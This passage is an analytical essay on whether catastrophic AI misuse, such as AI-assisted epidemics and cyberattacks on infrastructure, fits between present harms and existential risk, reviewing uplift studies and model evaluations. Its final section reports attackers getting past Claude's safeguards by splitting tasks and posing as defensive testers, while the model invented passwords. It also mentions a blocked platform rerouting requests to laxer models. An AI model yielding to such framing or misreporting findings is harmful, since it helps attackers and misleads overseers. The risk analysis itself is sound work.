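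Human control is a more durable boundary. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, described a neglected region of "mid-term effects", where AI transforms societies while remaining mostly under human control. Catastrophic misuse belongs in this region because an attacker who uses an AI system as a tool controls it.

Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, asked whether the medium term might also give the two sides, which he calls presentists and futurists, something to agree on. Presentists tend to look for problems that are feasible, certain and urgent, while futurists look for very capable AI with extreme consequences. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that AI will be important by both standards during some intermediate period. The alternative is a "dead zone", in which AI is too uncertain to interest presentists and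 its consequences are too minor to interest futurists.

Baum found mixed support for the hypothesis across four subjects. Support was strongest for the institutions that govern AI, since institutions founded now may well last until human-level AI arrives. The UN Security Council, for example, still has the permanent members it got after the Second World War. Military uses gave the hypothesis some support, while the case was less clear for cooperation between AI developers and for the profit motive in AI companies. An AI-assisted epidemic looks like a better candidate than any of these, but it could also fall in the dead zone. A presentist might dismiss it as a guess about the future, and a strict futurist might regard ten million deaths as a passing misfortune if humanity recovered within a generation.

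### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. It needs six premises and reaches a weak conclusion as a step toward a strong one.

1. The two-way division places every AI concern under present harms or existential risk.
2. Catastrophic misuse is a serious concern, because within a few years someone could use AI to kill thousands of people or do damage on that scale.
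3. Catastrophic misuse is not a present harm, because it has not happened.
4. Catastrophic misuse is not an existential risk, because humanity would survive it.

The weak conclusion follows: present harms and existential risk do not cover everything.

5. The two sides quarrel because they think they must choose between harms that are certain but limited and harms that are extreme but speculative.
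6. Catastrophic misuse is extreme, near and fairly well understood, so nobody has to choose.

The strong conclusion is that the dispute dissolves.

A defender of the division can resist the weak conclusion by widening a label. Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, wants governments to address both kinds of risk, but she keeps the two headings and puts AI-assisted biological weapons under "existential". She defines existential risks as uses of AI that could cause catastrophic harm to humanity, which need not mean extinction. But much of the special case for preventing extinction rests on the people who would never be born, and that argument doesn't apply to an epidemic from which the world recovers.

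Widening the "present harms" label to cover near-term catastrophes works no better. Amodei's short-term category includes harms that are about to appear, so it could hold an epidemic that experts expected next year alongside biased software. But critics of the extinction debate value present harms as a category because anyone can observe them, which isn't true of an epidemic that hasn't happened yet.

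The premise that catastrophic misuse hasn't happened is true for now, but a successful attack would make such misuse a present harm. The sorting claim, that every concern falls on one side or the other, would then look stronger, because a case that had been hard to place would clearly fit on one side. The bundling claim would fail, because the list of present harms would include mass death.

Humanity's survival is part of the definition of catastrophic misuse, so the fourth premise can't be false. A real attack might still kill everyone, which would put it outside the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives rough figures for how many people one person could harm with the tools of the day: five with a rock, a hundred with a bomb, 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. It then supposes that a sufficiently transformative AI would let one person harm everyone alive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and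 Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that even aligned AGI, which would have the goals people meant it to have, creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Misuse therefore ranges from a stolen pension to extinction and will continue after the medium term ends, so the middle category covers only part of it.

The fifth premise, a claim about the people in the dispute, is only partly right. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the tension between certainty and extremity is perhaps a central cause of the split. But they also describe a 2016 exchange in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and so did not share Bostrom's fears. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really differed over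 how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. A new medium-term danger would not settle that disagreement.

No definition can establish the remaining claims, that catastrophic misuse is a serious concern and that it is extreme, near and fairly well understood. Catastrophic misuse requires an AI system that gives attackers real uplift, meaning that they can do more with it than with other available tools. It also requires someone who wants mass death enough to see a long project through and who can get past the defences that have stopped others.

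### Objections

A critic might say that intermediate harms don't undermine the division, just as dusk doesn't abolish the difference between day and night. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that labels such as "near-term" and "long-term" are useful if people define them precisely. The critic is right about distinctions in general, but dusk lies between day and night on a single scale, brightness, while the epidemic has to be placed on two. It is close to a present harm on capabilities and much closer to extinction on extremity.

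A better comparison is a zoologist who sorts all animals into small ones that live on land and large ones that live in the sea. An elephant is large but lives on land, so it is a counterexample to the scheme rather than a borderline case. It shows that size and habitat are separate traits. The scheme would still work well enough in a country that had only mice and whales.

Many ethics researchers would say they care about whom AI harms and who holds power over it, rather than when the harm occurs. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. Senator Josh Hawley raised a similar worry about power at the 2023 hearing, when he imagined AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations that were practically governments and called this "the true nightmare". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential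 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One replied that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow structural harms such as rising inequality.

Part of this objection supports having a middle category. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors traced AI's harms to what people and corporations do with automated systems, which would include a terrorist using a chatbot. An epidemic would also be hardest on people who can't stay home from work or pay for a doctor, many of whom ethics researchers already worry about.

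The question of when AI causes harm is also partly a question of whom it harms. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces many futurists' concern for the long term to a principle of equality: if all lives have equal value, then arguably future lives do too. He finds it ironic that the same principle lies behind opposition to racial bias. For people who accept this reasoning, choosing a time horizon means choosing whose lives to count. An epidemic in 2028 would kill people who are alive now, so even someone who gives no weight to future generations has a reason to prevent it.

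The objection is much more effective against the strong conclusion. Suppose two people agree that an AI-assisted epidemic is a real danger but disagree about whether a company should publish the weights of its best model, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers. One opposes publication because an attacker could strip out the safeguards. The other supports it because secrecy would leave a few firms with far too much power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both concerns in papers that deal seriously with the two fields, and they describe the central disagreement as being about how much centralised control over AI is justified.

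Amodei's 2026 essay contains the same tension. He devotes a long section to terrorists and disturbed individuals, then says people should probably worry substantially more about established powers using AI to seize control. A measure that keeps powerful models away from terrorists could make it easier for those powers to do so.

A sceptic could also say that the middle category is as speculative as extinction. Marcus admitted that "we have no earthly idea" how likely his scenarios were. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and a sceptic could say the same of worrying about an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, since none has happened yet.

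This objection fails as a defence of the two-way division, because if being speculative were enough to exclude a concern, extinction would be excluded too and only present harms would remain. Some critics would welcome that result, so the objection still needs a factual answer. Epidemics have happened, and terrorists have tried to kill on a large scale. Researchers can also give volunteers a current model and measure how much it helps them with parts of the work such an attack requires. Nobody can run a comparable experiment with a superintelligence. Claims about misuse may still turn out to be false when tested.

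The gap in certainty may also be narrowing because existential risk is becoming less speculative. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said shortly before the launch of that year's International AI Safety Report that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The examples were early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). These relate more to loss of control than to misuse. As such evidence builds up, the middle category loses some of what made it distinctive.

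### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The weak conclusion is that anyone who takes extinction by AI seriously despite its uncertainty should also take an AI-assisted epidemic seriously, unless evidence shows that AI gives attackers no real help. This doesn't depend on the chance of such an epidemic being high, or on the two sides of the debate agreeing about anything else.

The strong conclusion requires catastrophic misuse to be extreme, near and fairly well understood at the same time, and it would probably fail even then. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that malicious use is a growing subject in both fields. Ethics conferences now publish papers on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. But this shared concern has not yet produced much shared work on making models robust against attack. None of the papers that tried to build common ground dealt with that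 problem, while a fifth of the papers in the "disengagement" group did.

They also think some disagreements are irreducible because they come from values, and they want researchers to separate these from disputes about facts. The risk of catastrophic misuse could change the mind of someone who ignored extreme dangers only because they seemed far away, but it gives no reason to change sides to someone who puts the worst-off first or who counts future people equally with the living.

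The factual premises may also hold for one weapon but not another. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but he considers them much less likely to kill people. No AI-assisted epidemic is known to have happened. Cyberattacks may therefore be the better example of a near and certain danger, and epidemics of an extreme one.

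## AI-assisted biological weapons

Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that large-scale misuse of AI might be two to three years away, and he was thinking mainly of biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps in making one require specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. The models of the day could supply some of that knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from their rate of improvement, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would supply all of it by 2025 or 2026 if nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

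He gave the senators only a broad summary and offered the details in private. That was sensible, but it means outsiders can't check what Anthropic found in 2023, though they can partly check the forecast.

The forecast concerns what models can do without safeguards and doesn't predict an attack. Companies have since added safeguards, so the absence of any known AI-assisted epidemic doesn't refute it. Researchers can still test the forecast if a company switches the safeguards off for a study. They can then compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, and the difference between the two groups is the uplift.

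### Questions and plans

The easiest way to check whether a model has dangerous knowledge is to test it. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), has 322 questions, combining text and images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

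A score like that shows that a model has the kind of knowledge Amodei was worried about, much of which virologists normally learn from colleagues in the lab. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody in the test uses the model to do anything. The test also uses questions that experts wrote in technical language. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

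A better test has novices answer the questions, some with a model and some without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with several sets of computer-based problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The odds of a correct answer were about four times higher for people with a model, and accuracy rose from roughly 5% to just over 17%. The assisted novices still got most answers wrong, but the questions are hard, and on many of the tests they did about as well as experts or better. The gain was largest in a programming task, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. Only a long-form virology test showed no clear difference, with novices scoring 0.58 without a model and 0.53 with one.

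Planning exercises come closer to what an attacker would do. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, which the RAND Corporation published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked about a dozen small teams to play attackers and gave them several weeks to plan. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable each plan was and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

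OpenAI published a larger study in the same month. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers for accuracy out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. With so few participants, neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

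Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used models far weaker than today's. Even with better models, graders could judge only whether a plan looks workable on paper, not whether the person who wrote it could do lab work such as keeping cells alive for a week.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues tested this directly, in the largest trial of its kind so far. Between June and August 2025 they brought 153 people to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, half of them studying a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological safety filters turned off.

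Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no biology teaching. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

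The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result does not prove that the models were useless. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

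Other measures favoured the group with AI. In that group, 69% learned to grow cells to the required standard, against 55% of those without AI, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with AI also reached the standard about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

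The participants' behaviour helps to explain why models that outscore virologists in an exam made so little difference in the laboratory. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a novice had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

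The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But a determined attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask a friend for help, which participants could not do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, partly because models have improved and people are getting better at using them.

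### Anthropic's two thresholds

No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a 2026 model yet. Most of the public evidence about newer models comes from their developers, who test each model before release to decide what safeguards it needs. Anthropic's tests are the most useful for checking Amodei's forecast because they address nearly the same question.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if, in Anthropic's words, it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background and adds that the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity mainly limits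 the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic has become less sure that its models cannot meaningfully help sophisticated attackers. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger protections as a precaution, with beginners and known weapons in mind. It says its tests that year clearly showed that such models could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user. It treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic called ruling out CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

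Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, to be below CB-2. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), the model had several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to substitute for scarce experts. In November Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 as well.

The evidence for that last judgement includes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed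 without the model. These estimates and opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model.

The plans were poor. No report, from this exercise or earlier ones, has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept showing what Anthropic calls "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but has reservations about the method. The scores rise a little with each model, nobody has said what score would cross that threshold, and he doubts that such exercises would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

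The CB-2 threshold has also moved, because Anthropic reworded it in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older wording was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To cross the newer threshold, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model can give a competent team a great deal of help without replacing anyone, and that is roughly how Anthropic described Mythos 5 without its safeguards. Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the threshold under the older wording.

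Amodei's forecast was right about the direction of change but probably somewhat early about its extent. By July 2026, when his three years ended, Anthropic was treating its best models as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon. That is close to what he predicted, but less than supplying "all the missing pieces". Anthropic was also assessing its own chief executive's forecast, using tests that outsiders can see only in part. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides more independent and less alarming evidence, but it ended a year before the deadline.

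Amodei's condition about safeguards held only partly. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company changed Fable 5's filters in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they had been stopping too much of ordinary users' harmless work. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Its filters don't cover other companies' models, and Amodei had warned in 2023 that attackers might steal a model or adapt a freely available one.

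### Five cases from 2026

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are the best public evidence of what people in this field ask a frontier model to do. Each project had both a peaceful and a harmful use.

| Research | Peaceful use | Harmful use | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that help chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Blocked the original requests |
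| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Early recognition of a natural pandemic strain | Creation of such a strain | Restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox disable immune defences | Weakening a virus | Strengthening one | Let the requests through |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | Painkillers and other drugs | Paralysing agents | Let most requests through |
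| Redesign of toxins by computer | Drugs | New toxic agents | Let most requests through |

Anthropic had reasons for suspicion beyond the evaded regional restrictions and vague progress reports. The chikungunya grant application appeared to be for civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The bird flu researcher was affiliated with a credible institution but used an anonymous email address.

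Much of this could have an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide his location to use Claude for anything, even a cancer study. Scientists also keep unpublished work vague for fear of rivals. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries partly because of uncertainty about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina is less careful and presents the five cases as examples of people already trying to use AI to do harm.

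Anthropic also searched a month of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that these countries do serious research with possible military uses and want American models for it, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

These cases show fairly little about uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design from two weak models. Claude contributed more to the work on relatives of smallpox, where Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, but the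 filters allowed the requests because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The two toxin projects got through because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices, and a trained chemist working on a new compound falls outside that design. No filter that checks only the text of a request can distinguish a compound that will become a painkiller from one that will become a poison. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

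Even the successful blocks had limited effect. The chikungunya requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. After Anthropic's filters blocked them, the platform's developer routed sensitive questions to more permissive models from other companies. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the write-up.

### Skill, materials and delivery

Many biologists think the discussion gives too much weight to knowledge. Jetelina, who shares this objection, argues that AI speeds up reading the literature, predicting protein shapes and planning experiments, but somebody must still grow and handle a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory. She expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. She considers it an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is manual skill, equipment and the time needed to retry after a failure.

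Another obstacle is that viruses tend not to be both very lethal and very contagious. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles spreads faster than any other virus but kills comparatively few. According to Portside's article, this trade-off is very hard to get around, though not impossible. Smallpox was an exception, spreading well and killing around three in ten of the people it infected.

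An attacker must also obtain materials without alarming suppliers, and then expose a large number of people. The trial by Hong and colleagues included neither step, yet only about one participant in 17 completed the core tasks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but nobody died. That failure only partly supports the objection, because good advice might have prevented some of the sect's mistakes.

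How much AI helps a novice build a biological weapon depends heavily on which steps it can help with. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon takes five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, which gives about a 3% chance of completing all five. If AI raises the chance at every step to 70%, the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the chance of completing all five rises more than fivefold, to about 17%.

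Now suppose that one of the five steps is delivery, that the attacker has only a 1% chance of managing it, and that AI doesn't help with it. AI then raises the overall chance of success from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 400. That is nearly a fourfold increase, but success remains very unlikely. People who stress hands-on work and people who stress uplift could both be right about this attacker, since the first group is describing the level of risk and the second how much it has grown.

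The example assumes that the steps are independent, but real steps are not, and the trial showed no sign of gains multiplying in this way. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated an improvement of only about 1.3 times, and that estimate was also compatible with no improvement.

The usual reply is that novices are the wrong people to study. A working virologist already has practical skills, a laboratory and an account with suppliers, so more knowledge might help her much more than it would help an undergraduate. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. One case proves little, and five deaths are far from a catastrophe, but the sender got further with biological weapons than the well-funded Aum Shinrikyo did.

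Some evidence supports the reply. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists with doctorates gained more from GPT-4 than students, although chance could explain both gains. Hong and colleagues think trained users can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which might be why other studies have found that AI speeds up professional researchers' work. Anthropic's stated worry about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers, and all five of its cases involve professionals.

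Trained people also need less help. Uplift is what a model adds to what someone could already do, so a virologist who could make a known weapon alone gains only time from a model that explains how. The largest gains probably go to people with some of the necessary expertise, such as a biologist from a neighbouring field, or a team that lacks one speciality and can't recruit for it without attracting attention. For novel weapons, Anthropic's latest exercise suggests that models are still poor at judging which ideas are new and which details matter, which is where such people most need an expert. A team reproducing a known weapon would depend much less on that judgement.

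There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and how many of them would want to kill on a large scale is a separate question. Delivery is also as hard for a virologist as for anyone else. The reply therefore shows that trials with novices can miss an important part of the danger, but not that this part is large.

The case against dividing AI concerns into present harms and existential risk is strongest if catastrophic misuse is extreme, near and fairly well understood. An engineered epidemic would be extreme. It is near in the sense that the maker of some of the most capable models already treats them as able to help with known weapons. It is less well understood, because the most careful public experiment studied beginners using 2025 models, while the greater worry is trained people using 2026 models. Researchers could run a similar trial with biologists from neighbouring fields,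 using a harmless virus and a current model with its filters off. This would cost more than testing a chatbot on another set of exam questions, but it would provide much more evidence about whether Amodei was right.

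## AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure

Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computer systems, which makes AI-enabled cyberattacks easier to study than AI-assisted epidemics. The damage could range from a family's locked photographs to a country left without electricity in winter, so present harm and possible catastrophe differ only in degree. Attacks made without AI show how much damage hackers can already do.

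### Attacks made without AI

NotPetya is the usual point of comparison because it is thought to be the most costly cyberattack to date. Russian military hackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. On 27 June 2017 they sent NotPetya to its customers through the program's update system. The malware encrypted files on the computers it reached and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because nobody could decrypt the files. It also spread by itself, and within hours it had reached other countries through the networks of multinational firms with offices in Ukraine.

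The attack cost the drug maker Merck $870 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 history in Wired. Maersk had to rebuild some 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and it was lucky to recover as fast as it did. The only surviving copy of the data it needed to restart its network was in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived.

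NotPetya spread through ordinary security failures. A small supplier had poor security, and thousands of companies installed its updates without checking them. Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw three months earlier, but many firms hadn't applied it. Firms that had applied it were still exposed if they missed a single machine, because the malware could collect passwords there and use them to log in to the others. Few firms had separated their offices' networks to slow its spread.

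| Attack | Effect | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity for up to six hours | Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Disrupted a third of English hospital trusts, with about 19,000 cancelled appointments | A researcher found a way to switch the malware off |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Companies rebuilt their networks over days or weeks |
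| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Blocked much of American medical billing for weeks and cost the owner about $3 billion | The owner lent money to clinics while engineers rebuilt the system |

These attacks killed few people, if any. In one of the clearest cases so far, a patient died after a 2024 ransomware attack on a London pathology company. The hospital trust said a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in the death.

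Natural disasters give some idea of what a much longer outage would do. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to more than four million homes in Texas, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for months, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about half a year. The storms did other damage too, so these figures overstate what a blackout alone would do. To kill thousands of people, which is OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, an attacker would probably have to keep the power off across a large region for weeks. The hackers in Ukraine kept it off for six hours. Past attacks have come closer to OpenAI's threshold for economic damage, which is about twenty times the damage NotPetya caused.

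### What models can do in tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first.

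The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried Mythos Preview on a "cyber range", a simulated network built for practising attacks. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

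Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment and so comes closer to an attack on infrastructure. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack such equipment. A later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Both ranges were easy in important ways, because the model started inside the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms.

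AISI also measures the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, judged by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The newest models succeeded so often on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly.

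Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguished two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit (the code that takes advantage of the flaw). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The 90% confidence interval ran from three to thirteen months, so the jump was probably real but its size is uncertain.

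The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a large search with older models might also have found many of these flaws. Results from curl, a heavily checked open-source program, support that reading. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and identifying dangerous flaws more accurately, which saves human reviewers a great deal of time.

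By the end of the year the institute needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

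Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but took longer and cost more than twice as much. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired or built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

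The test conditions limit what anyone can infer from this result. The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company's network. Switching the safeguards off is still the right way to measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because fifteen hours gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice an intruder.

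AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability than for the first, since it was one simulated network rather than many real critical systems.

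Results on other tests are less uniform. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The prices are perhaps the most important part of the Zero Energy result. About 670 losses the size of Maersk's would total $200 billion, roughly the bottom of OpenAI's financial threshold. At $168 each, 670 break-ins would cost about $113,000 in model usage. That figure understates the price of a catastrophe because it leaves out getting into each network, evading its defenders and doing damage that backups can't undo. But skilled labour used to make hundreds of simultaneous intrusions too expensive for almost everyone except states, and that limit is disappearing.

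### What attackers have done with AI

Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks largely as hypothetical, while the 2026 edition could cite real ones. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed one of these. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them.

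The attackers chose the targets and built a system that ran Claude with little supervision. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret.

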